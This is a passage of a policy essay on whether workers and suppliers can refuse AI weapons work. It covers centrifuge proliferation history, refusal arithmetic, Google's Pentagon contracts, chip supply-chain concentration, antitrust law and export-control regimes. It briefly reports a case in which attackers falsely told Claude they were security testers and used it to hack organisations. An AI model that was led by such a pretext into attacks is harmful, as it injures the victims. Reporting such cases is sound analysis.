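| Gemini 2.5 | over 3,000 authors | Includes many part-time contributors |
| Llama 3 | over 500 authors | Leaves out people who worked on it only briefly |
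| DeepSeek-V3 | about 200 authors | Includes data annotators and business staff |
| Swift racing drone | 6 authors | Leaves out everything that makes a drone a weapon |

### Kemp's study of gas centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope, uranium-238, drifts towards the wall and leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Operators pass the gas through many centrifuges until it is rich enough for a bomb. Kemp asked whether supplier countries could keep this technology from a state that wanted it.

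*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) draws on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. That article puts the number of centrifuge programmes at 21.

According to Kemp's chapter in *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), edited by Sokolski, 17 of the 20 countries started with small, simple machines that export restrictions do not effectively control. Kemp counts 14 that developed these machines to a level suitable for making weapons without foreign help, while Jenkins counts 13 in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*.

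Groups of 10 to 20 engineers built centrifuge prototypes in one to two years. The American and British programmes both started in 1960 with engineers who knew essentially nothing about centrifuges and had the sort of tools found in a college machine shop. Neither had more than 15 technical staff, yet both had a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. Australia's programme began with three people, never exceeded six, and took almost six years, the slowest on record. Programmes with known dates took 25 months on average, give or take 11.

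Building the plant takes more people, but they need less skill. About 5,000 simple centrifuges can produce 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, roughly enough for one early implosion bomb. Kemp thinks an assembly line making 20 centrifuges a day might need 15 to 30 workers, and it would finish all 5,000 in 250 working days. The British hired unskilled labourers to make parts for their pilot plant. A German firm offered similar machines in 1959 for about $1,800 each in 2012 money, so 5,000 would cost $9 million, not counting the building, pipes and control systems.

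Kemp concluded that denying supplies could not stop a determined state from building simple centrifuges, partly because they need so few controlled parts. Export rules cover finished centrifuge rotors made of high-strength metal, but most countries could buy the unshaped metal and the tools to form it. The rules also cover the electrical drives that run centrifuges at high speed, but the British ran their first centrifuges with hi-fi amplifiers.

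Governments can also ban the sale of any ordinary item to a weapons programme, but only if they suspect the programme exists. Centrifuge plants are easy to hide because they emit little that satellites or chemical sensors can detect. The Soviet Union opened its first in 1957, and the United States learned of it about 34 years later, from the Russians. This is also a reason to be cautious about the leak arithmetic above, since a secretive state kept whole factories secret for decades. Libya's programme escaped detection for about 16 years. Countries that bought from smugglers were easier to catch, because intelligence agencies were watching the smugglers.

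In an early estimate, published by the National Security Archive, the US government predicted that one class of countries would need about nine years to develop centrifuges, or seven if they knew of American progress, and that a weaker class could not do it without foreign advisers. Kemp's average is much shorter, which makes the technology look harder to keep scarce, although the government's estimate may cover more than reaching a design ready for mass production.

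Kemp recommends working on states' reasons for wanting a bomb, but he would keep controls. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he considers them useful against high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, adds that controls force a state to spend time solving problems it could otherwise have avoided by buying what it needed. Some states never solve these problems. Kemp told MIT News that their own political and bureaucratic institutions seemed to have limited Libya and possibly Iraq, and that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse.

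His average comes from programmes that succeeded, so it shows how long success took but is little help in estimating how often attempts fail. It also covers only the centrifuges, and a bomb programme must also obtain uranium, convert it to gas and design the weapon. Brazil's centrifuge effort alone began with perhaps 10 to 20 people and grew to between 100 and 150.

Sastry and colleagues compare an AI chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant, and find the analogy encouraging but imperfect. Its biggest flaw is that a college machine shop can make a simple centrifuge but not an AI chip. Kemp's result therefore fits a drone developer with a $249 module much better than a government trying to train a frontier model. His team sizes matter in both cases, because a government looking for 15 engineers needs only 15 to agree, however many others refuse.

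### How many would have to refuse

Suppose a project needs 200 specialists and 10,000 people have the right skills. If 90% of them refuse, 1,000 are still willing, five times as many as the project needs. In general, if a project needs *n* people from a pool of *N* and a share *r* refuses, it runs short only when *N*(1 − *r*) is less than *n*, which means *r* is greater than 1 − *n*/*N*.

| People needed | Size of pool | Share that must refuse |
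| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 10,000 | over 99.9% |
| 15 | 10,000 | over 99.8% |
| 200 | 10,000 | over 98% |
| 200 | 1,000 | over 80% |
| 200 | 300 | over 33% |

The formula overstates how many people an employer can hire, because not everyone who is willing is available. Many specialists are foreign citizens who can't get a security clearance, or have a better-paid job, or won't move to a military base. If the project in the example can hire only 15% of the 1,000 willing people, it gets 150. A 90% refusal would then leave it 50 people short, at least until it raised salaries or trained some graduates. Refusal can also reduce the quality of the staff before it reduces their number, if the best engineers have the most alternatives.

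Even so, many weapons fit the top rows of the table. Joseph Redmon, who led the team of four that created the original YOLO object detector, announced in February 2020 that he had stopped doing computer-vision research because of its military applications and threat to privacy. Few people's refusal could have had more effect, but two months later Alexey Bochkovskiy and two colleagues published YOLOv4, and Ultralytics released YOLOv5 that June. Redmon had published his code, so his successors built on it.

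### When one firm has the knowledge

Refusal is more promising in the case described in the bottom row of the table. A few hundred people at one company may be the only ones who know how to run a particular system, and if a third of them refuse, the company can't operate it properly.

OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023 how much power staff can have over a company. After the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, more than 700 of the roughly 770 staff threatened to leave, and the company reinstated him within five days. They weren't refusing military work on moral grounds, and their threat carried unusually little risk because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. People who refuse weapons work can rarely expect so many colleagues to join them or another employer to have already offered them a job.

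Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine influential engineers at Google had refused to build an "air gap", a feature that isolates a customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed it for sensitive government work, including military contracts. Google postponed the feature but later sold an air-gapped cloud for classified work, so the engineers only delayed it. A small group can't expect to achieve much more than a delay once its employer has time to hire or persuade others.

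A firm also keeps control of its knowledge only as long as the people who have it stay or keep quiet. The basic Soviet centrifuge, which captured German and Austrian scientists had helped to perfect by 1953, was secret until the Soviet Union sent the prisoners home in 1956. According to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's volume, they remembered its principles. In 1957 American intelligence interviewed one of them, West Germany hired two, and Dutch designers met one at a conference. In 1958 the United States commissioned Gernot Zippe, one of the two West Germany had hired, to replicate the machine, and then published his reports. The US government soon tried to classify centrifuge research across the West, but nine countries had successful programmes within a decade.

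*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, in Physics Today, recounts how Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs while working for Urenco in the Netherlands. Kemp argues that Khan's drawings were incomplete, described a machine that was very hard to make, and probably slowed Pakistan down. Experienced people were more useful than documents. Iraq's programme, which began in 1987, floundered until several disaffected German engineers helped it build a modified Urenco machine.

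A small pool of experts can stop a project only if nearly all of them refuse permanently. An engineer who leaves a scrupulous company for an unscrupulous one contributes more to the weapon than one who stays and deliberately works slowly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) similarly argues that export controls on AI may become largely ineffective as experts move to the countries that offer the greatest rewards and the most powerful computing.

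### Google, from Maven to the Pentagon agreement

Google is the best test of staff refusal because its employees won the first time. In 2017 the company joined Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". More than 4,000 eventually signed, about 5% of the roughly 85,000 employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told its staff that it would let the contract lapse in March 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

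By the arithmetic above, a 5% refusal should have achieved nothing, and Google still had enough engineers to do the work. It gave way anyway, apparently because managers decided that the contract wasn't worth the damage to morale, recruitment and reputation. Whether such a refusal works depends on who the managers are and how much they value the contract.

The Pentagon continued Maven without Google, and there is little sign that the protest delayed it. Business Insider reported in December 2019 that Palantir, a data-analysis company willing to do military work, had taken over Google's part. In February 2024 an American military official told Bloomberg that Maven's software had helped to identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven system.

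Google then returned to military work in stages. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, together with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In May about 200 employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts. They were also about 5% of the workforce, in this case the laboratory's, but the contracts continued. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and James Manyika, also of Google, wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI.

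In April 2026 Google announced an agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of BBC reporting, the Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose except domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. How much this exception restricts the Pentagon depends largely on who decides what is appropriate.

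The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, named Google and seven other companies on 1 May, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). 王 lists the others as OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and the startup Reflection. The Pentagon had to find a replacement for Google in 2018, but this time it already had several other companies under contract.

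Several employees resigned, and this account comes mostly from them. In June, a Google director left over the contracts and said that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). A month later, the researcher Alex Turner published *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, an essay about fighting the deal from inside. He says that senior managers insisted Google wouldn't give in to the Pentagon, that nobody evaluated the framework of limits he had drafted, and that the company then quietly signed.

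Two more DeepMind employees left in October. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon uses its AI and could see little of that use. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes the interviews at length. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had combined sick leave with holiday to stop working the day after the April announcement. Google replied that it reviews such contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI principles, and that it has policies against retaliation.

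These resignations had less leverage than the 2018 protest. Maven needed engineers to build something for the Pentagon, whereas the new agreement gives the Pentagon models that Google has already trained for everyone. Liguori's work at DeepMind had started with routing power through the electrical grid, so Google lost a good engineer when she left, but the Pentagon did not obviously lose anything. A colleague who stayed told the BBC that many motivated employees could leave, but that there was also "a pipeline of people" at the start of their careers who could replace them.

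Disclosure may be getting harder too. Liguori says that her contract forbids her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that people there fear retaliation. She spoke out anyway, but if most of her colleagues stay silent, outsiders will learn less about what the models do for the military, and managers will face less of the pressure that swayed them in 2018.

### AI as a replacement for staff

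An employer can also respond to refusal by automating work so that it needs fewer people. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

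That figure doesn't mean one engineer can now replace 45, because engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work, and a company that can produce code easily will write some that it wouldn't have bothered with before. A more relevant figure comes from a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, in which Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If that work had needed no human time, a team of 200 could have shrunk to 148. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but after such a fast rise in six months, the August figure will soon be out of date.

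Weapons developers may save less, because much of their work isn't software. A program can test new code in seconds and try again a thousand times overnight, but testing a drone takes an airframe, a range and decent weather, and a bad failure destroys the prototype. The Russian drone that missed its target in Zaporizhzhia apparently couldn't get round a building, a kind of fault that developers often discover only by flying. Simulation helps, as it did for Swift, but somebody has to check it against real flights.

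Suppose a project needs 200 specialists, 80 to write software and 120 to build and test hardware. If AI replaces nine in ten of the software staff, the project still needs 128 people. If 10,000 people are qualified for the work, stopping the project would then require 98.7% of them to refuse, up from 98%. If only 300 are qualified, the share rises from 33% to 57%. AI therefore weakens refusal most in small, specialised fields, where it had the best chance of working.

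Workers won't necessarily be able to stop a project by refusing to build its hardware either. The British milkmen Kemp describes made centrifuge parts on an assembly line, and unskilled workers are much easier to replace than physicists. Only the few staff who can design the hardware and work out why it fails have real leverage. Kemp expects modern machine tools, desktop computers and published research to make even their job easier than it was in the 1960s.

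When a project replaces engineers with an AI model, part of the decision to refuse passes from its staff to the company that trains the model, because developers train their models to decline some requests. The Pentagon seems to have noticed this, as The Intercept reported in September 2026 that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI designed to rarely refuse requests.

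## How many suppliers would have to refuse?

A weapons project needs only one company willing to sell it chips, so refusal works only if every company that could fill the order refuses. Only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, but dozens of manufacturers and a great many resellers could supply a module that runs a drone's camera software.

### Market shares at each stage

ASML is still the only maker of EUV lithography machines. TSMC's share of foundry revenue reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures include revenue from cheap chips for cars and washing machines. TSMC has an even larger share of the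 most advanced chips, where only Samsung and Intel seriously compete with it.

Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix had 50% of second-quarter revenue from it, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to rounded figures in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). These shares can change fast. Samsung had only 21% a quarter earlier, and the research firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter (Kwon, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, 2026). This may be partly because SK Hynix had trouble getting its newest memory certified. If so, large customers can move between memory makers within a few months.

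Five companies design most AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Nvidia's chips probably provide around 60% of the world's AI compute. Google held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This implies a world total of about 20 million. Google's own chips provided almost 4 million of its 5 million, so Google designed about a fifth of the world's AI compute.

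The cloud market has many more suppliers. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their total of 61% is slightly below the 63% reported a year earlier in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Oracle and Alibaba have 4% each, SpaceX has 3%, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce have 2% each. Twelve more companies have around 1% each, worth about $1.7 billion a quarter, but some of them mainly sell software and couldn't rent out thousands of AI chips.

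Nobody has reliable market-share figures for edge chips, because the category overlaps with processors for phones, cameras and cars. Nvidia's competitors include Qualcomm, Texas Instruments and Ambarella in the United States, NXP in the Netherlands, Hailo in Israel, and Rockchip and Horizon Robotics in China.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Largest shares | What the supplier usually knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
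| EUV lithography | 1 | ASML 100% | Which chipmaker has the machine |
| Advanced foundries | 3 | TSMC 72.5% of all foundry revenue | Whose design it is making |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Which chip the memory is for |
| AI chip design | 5 | Nvidia about 60%, Google about 20% | The first buyer, who may be a reseller |
| Cloud | 21 with about 1% or more | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | The customer's account, bills and basic usage |
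| Edge chips | Dozens | No reliable figures | The distributor |

Suppliers at one end of the chain therefore have the most power to cut off supply, while those at the other end know the most about the customer. ASML could cut off supply at its stage alone. A cloud provider is much more likely to recognise the customer, but it has 20 sizeable competitors. Edge chips have both problems, because many companies make them and most of those companies sell through distributors to buyers they never meet.

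A company near the top of the chain, such as TSMC, could try to use its customers' knowledge by supplying only chip designers that make cloud providers promise to turn away weapons projects. But TSMC would have to be willing to stop supplying a designer when a cloud provider broke that promise, and losing a customer like Nvidia would cost it a lot of money. It would also depend on cloud providers to report their weapons contracts, and a provider that wanted such a contract would have good reason not to report it.

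### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose a buyer needs one willing supplier out of *N*, and each supplier refuses with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is *q*^*N*.

| Number of suppliers | Chance that all refuse if each does with probability 0.9 | Probability each needs for a 90% chance that all refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 96.5% |
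| 10 | 35% | 99% |
| 21 | 11% | 99.5% |

Suppliers watch each other and respond to the same news, so their refusals may spread. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a scandal about the customer, and each of ten suppliers refuses with probability 0.99 if there is a scandal and 0.81 if there isn't. Each supplier's overall chance of refusing is 90%. The chance that all ten refuse is 51%, compared with 35% if they decided independently. If all ten always followed the same leader, it would be 90%.

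Pressure on all suppliers at once can also make a joint refusal less likely. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that a government threatens all ten companies with the loss of other business, and that each company refuses with probability 0.5 if threatened. The chance that all ten refuse under the threat is then close to zero, which lowers the overall chance that all ten refuse from 51% to 34%. The Pentagon's agreements with eight AI and cloud companies in spring 2026 suggest that suppliers can move together towards military work as well as away from it.

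Averages also hide differences between companies. If nine suppliers always refuse and the tenth always sells, the average refusal probability is 0.9 but the buyer gets its chips every time. Something close to this happened with Maven, when Google's withdrawal left an opening for Palantir, which wanted military work.

### When the remaining suppliers are too small

*N* should include only the suppliers that can fill the order. Almost any cloud provider with AI chips can rent out a single chip, but few can provide 29,000 for 100 days, as the 10^26 FLOP training run in the earlier example would require.

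Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. If the five American companies refused and the buyer couldn't use the Chinese companies' chips, other owners would still have about 24%, or 4.8 million H100-equivalents. The training run would need only 0.6% of that. But those chips belong to many owners, who already use most of them, and a training run is hard to split between distant sites because its chips constantly exchange results. Perhaps only a handful of owners outside the big five would have enough chips for a run the size of Grok 4's, which used an estimated 145,000.

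Location narrows a buyer's choice further. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins surveyed six large American and Chinese cloud providers in October 2023 and found 187 cloud regions, or clusters of data centres. At least one of the Nvidia AI chips in the survey was available in 101 of them, but only nine offered the H100, then the newest: eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. The survey left out smaller providers, private clusters and Google's own chips, and H100s have spread widely since then. A buyer that needs new chips within a year of their release may still have far fewer regions to choose from than one that can use older chips.

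Capacity matters much less for inference, because a buyer can run separate copies of a model with several providers. Capacity also matters less for components than the shortage of memory might suggest. If SK Hynix refused a buyer that needed 1% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, Samsung and Micron would have to divert about 2% of their output to that buyer. Both have sold out, so the buyer would have to outbid their existing customers. A defence ministry could probably afford to do so.

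### Why suppliers struggle to refuse together

In a hypothetical example, any one of ten suppliers could fill a contract for a weapon and earn $100 million in profit. The managers of one supplier would give up some money to prevent the weapon, but their refusal makes a difference only if the other nine also refuse. If each of the nine independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that they all refuse is 39%. Managers who care only about the result should then refuse only if preventing the weapon is worth more than $258 million to them, compared with $100 million if they were the only supplier. If each of the others had a 50% chance of refusing, the threshold would be $51 billion. Managers who want to prevent the weapon may therefore sell just because they expect their rivals to.

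Some reasons for refusing don't depend on what rivals do. Managers may not want to take part in killing people, or may want to keep their staff, as Google apparently did in 2018. An agreement among suppliers could help managers who want their refusal to affect weapons development, but only if each supplier could check that the others were keeping to it. Classified contracts make checking difficult. The reward for cheating also grows as more companies comply, because the last willing seller can charge more.

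An agreement could also break competition law. In the United States, a company acting alone may generally choose its customers, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate* (1919). But Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the Court has applied it to group boycotts, in which competitors agree not to deal with someone. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Court ruled against them and held that their boycott would have been illegal even if the copying was also illegal. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a small appliance shop accused a large neighbour of getting manufacturers and distributors to cut it off. The Court held that such a boycott would be illegal even though shoppers had hundreds of other shops nearby.

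The Court has since narrowed this automatic ban. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), it looked at whether the group had market power or controlled something that competitors need. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), it said that the ban mainly concerns boycotts meant to stop suppliers or customers from dealing with a competitor. Cloud providers that agreed not to serve a missile programme wouldn't be trying to hurt a rival, so a court would probably weigh the agreement's effects on competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal.

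Suppliers could still lose an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Suppliers who argued that the world is safer if nobody sells would face the same difficulty.

Suppliers could also raise a free-speech defence. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court protected Black residents of a Mississippi county who had boycotted white merchants to demand equal rights. It denied that protection in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) to lawyers who had stopped taking publicly funded cases until their fees rose. Chip suppliers would have a better case than the lawyers because they would be giving up money instead of seeking it, but unlike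 the Mississippi boycotters, they would be competitors agreeing not to sell. None of these decisions settles the question.

US antitrust law has no general exemption for ethical boycotts. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defence. That might cover a joint refusal to supply a foreign adversary, but it is very unlikely to cover a refusal to supply the Pentagon. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, though a favourable answer wouldn't stop private lawsuits for triple damages. The safest thing they can do together is lobby for a legal ban, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust liability since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961).

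### How governments organise collective denial

Governments can avoid the competition-law problem and much of the cheating by requiring their own exporters to get licences. Three existing arrangements for nuclear and chemical weapons show how this works.

| Arrangement | What it lists | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 governments | Nuclear material, reactors and enrichment equipment; dual-use goods such as special metals and machine tools | Each government, through its own export licences |
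| Australia Group, 42 countries and the EU | More than 60 chemical precursors; chemical equipment; pathogens, toxins and biological equipment | Each government, through its own export licences |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 193 countries | Three schedules of toxic chemicals and precursors | National laws, with inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its members added the dual-use list in 1992, after inspectors learned how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its bomb programme. The group's rules aren't legally binding, and in 2008 its members exempted India from one of the main ones.

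Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s. Sastry and colleagues think political and technical controls on nuclear technology are probably part of the reason, and note that no terrorist has ever used a nuclear weapon. But alliances, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the cost of a bomb may explain much of the restraint, and Kemp's centrifuge study shows that determined states often got past the supply controls. North Korea built its arsenal partly with help from smuggling networks.

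The Australia Group was formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons, made partly from Western chemicals, against Iran. Its member governments tell each other which exports they have refused. Under a "no undercut" rule, a member consults the government that refused a sale before approving essentially the same one. This reduces what a government can gain by approving sales that others refuse, and chip-exporting governments could copy the rule fairly easily.

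The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further by banning the weapons themselves. Its members may not export the most dangerous scheduled chemicals to countries outside the treaty, and they must allow inspections of their factories. By 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes. That is strong evidence for the treaty as a whole, but little can be learned from it about how much denying precursors contributed.

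Criminal cases give some idea of what export controls fail to stop. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat over his sales of chemicals to Iraq in the 1980s, including more than 1,000 tonnes of an ingredient for mustard gas. In 2019 a Belgian court convicted three companies that had shipped chemicals to Syria without the required licences, including isopropanol, a common solvent that is also an ingredient of sarin. Export controls do even less to stop domestic purchases. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals through front companies, made sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

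The two supplier groups deny goods to outsiders but don't stop their members from arming themselves. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and all have nuclear weapons. A similar group for AI chips could obstruct foreign weapons projects while its members supplied their own armies. Stopping its members' own weapons projects too would take something like the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members have given up chemical weapons.

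### Can governments treat chips like enriched uranium?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and would verify that old ones had been scrapped. The proposal is aimed at terrorist groups and small pariah states, while the paper relies on deterrence for great powers.

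**Volume sold.** The world has about 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and a bomb takes roughly 25 kilograms, or 0.002% of it. The 29,000 chips in the training example are about 0.15% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, a share some 70 times larger. Inspectors could therefore count chips less accurately than uranium and still notice if enough to train a frontier model went missing. Outsiders' current estimates are too rough for this, since most of those in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Chip designers know their own sales much more precisely, so a register is feasible, but it would need millions of entries and a way to track resales.

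The small number of suppliers would help a refusal succeed. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to figures that Sastry and colleagues cite, whereas some stages of chip production have only one.

Governments can restrict weapons-grade uranium tightly without shutting down power stations, because most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5% or less, while weapons designers prefer about 90%. There is no similar threshold between the chips that hospitals use and those that armies use. Companies spent $168 billion on cloud services in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year before, according to Haranas. Even a small delay for each licence would therefore affect many harmless customers.

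AI chips are harder to hide than uranium. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium metal would fit in a large drinks carton, while the 29,000 chips would fill about 3,600 servers weighing around 470 tonnes. Once running, they would draw more power than a small town. Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably expect satellites to find undeclared data centres, but satellites can't be relied on to find centrifuge plants.

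Chips are easier to hide in transit. They aren't radioactive, so port detectors can't pick them up, and smugglers can split them into small shipments. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 A100s and H100s into China in 2024. The figure is very uncertain, but it is more than three times what the training run needs. One expert told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that such chips probably went to private clusters, because a public cloud provider caught using them could lose its business with Nvidia.

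Unlike uranium, chips could also help enforce the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using firmware, the software built into a chip, to shut the chip down in a forbidden country. The firmware would estimate the chip's location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. They accept that smugglers would defeat some of these controls.

**Rate of obsolescence.** A stolen stockpile of uranium-235 stays useful indefinitely, because its half-life is about 700 million years. AI chips generally last several years and lose their relative value sooner. In January 2026, the H100 brought in under 10% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue, less than four years after its launch, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI has estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grows about 2.3 times a year. At that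 rate, a smuggled cluster with 1% of the total would have less than 0.1% three years later.

Refusing to sell chips is more useful against a country trying to keep up with the frontier, because such a country has to keep smuggling in new ones. Refusal does little to stop a weapon that needs a fixed amount of computing, because an old chip still performs as many operations a second as it did when new, and better training methods get more out of each operation. The published parameters of an open-weight model don't wear out, and Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear equivalent to them, since a bomb design is of little use without the uranium.

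## Can a supplier tell a weapons project from a civilian one?

A supplier that wants to refuse weapons projects first has to identify them. This is easy when a defence ministry explicitly asks for a targeting system, but much harder when a little-known company rents eight chips to train an image-recognition model. Suppliers generally know who pays them and how much compute they provide, but few can see what the customer does with it.

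### What each supplier can see

A chipmaker sees the size of the order, the delivery address and the first buyer, which may be only a reseller. Nvidia now also asks neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, for their customer lists and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates chips, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which is based on reporting by The Information. Neoclouds can hardly refuse while chips are scarce. But a list of names doesn't show what each customer is doing, and a customer may be renting for somebody else.

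A cloud provider knows considerably more. Heim and colleagues compiled the information below from providers' privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers.

| What the provider can record | What it helps to establish | How a customer could mislead the provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | By falsifying much of it |
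| Type of chip and hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the customer is training a model or running one | By altering the work, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | The same, in more detail | By altering the work, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and training settings | Sometimes the purpose | Providers normally can't inspect these |

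Microsoft had no access to the customer's files when it reviewed the Israeli military's use of Azure in 2025, so it had to rely on its own business records. Knowing a customer's real name doesn't tell a supplier whether a project is for weapons, because a defence ministry also runs hospitals, pays salaries and forecasts the weather.

An AI developer that sells access to its model can see more than any other supplier, because it can read what customers type and what the model answers. But customers can lie in their prompts. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences. Anthropic noticed the activity and closed the accounts, but the group had already broken into a few of its targets.

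A developer can't see how its model is used when the model is installed on a customer's own network, as classified work may require, or when somebody downloads an open-weight model.

### Why a tank detector looks like a cyclist detector

Training an image-recognition model consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. The training program stores the labels as numbers too, so "cyclist" might be label 1 in one project and "tank" label 1 in another. The chip runs the same sequence of operations in both cases.

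A military developer may want fewer labels than a civilian one, but this hardly changes the amount of computation. YOLOv5x, the civilian detector described earlier, recognises 80 kinds of object. For each position in the image, it produces three candidate boxes, each with five numbers for the box and one for every label, for a total of 255 numbers. With ten labels, it would produce 45. Only the last layer changes, and the total number of operations falls by less than 1%. A provider measuring power use would see far larger differences between two civilian projects that used photographs of different sizes.

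Even a provider that could read a customer's files might not be able to tell a weapons project from a civilian one. VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs from Tianjin University, has labels for pedestrians, cars, vans and trucks. A city can use it to train a model that counts traffic, and an army can use it to train one that finds vehicles to attack. The two projects differ in the software that acts on the model's output. On a weapon, that software steers the drone towards a vehicle the model has detected, and it runs on the drone, where no cloud provider can see it.

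Photographs labelled with the names of particular tanks would be a better clue, but not proof, because a charity that documents war damage from aerial photographs might use the same labels.

Other kinds of weapons project raise the same difficulty to different degrees. A program that looks for flaws in software does the same work for the software's owner as for an intruder, so the supplier would have to know whether the owner had agreed. A model that predicts whether a molecule is toxic can help chemists avoid poisons or find them. In the experiment described earlier, Urbina and colleagues took a model meant to penalise toxicity and made it reward toxicity instead, which would not have visibly changed how much electricity the computers used.

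### Screening customers step by step

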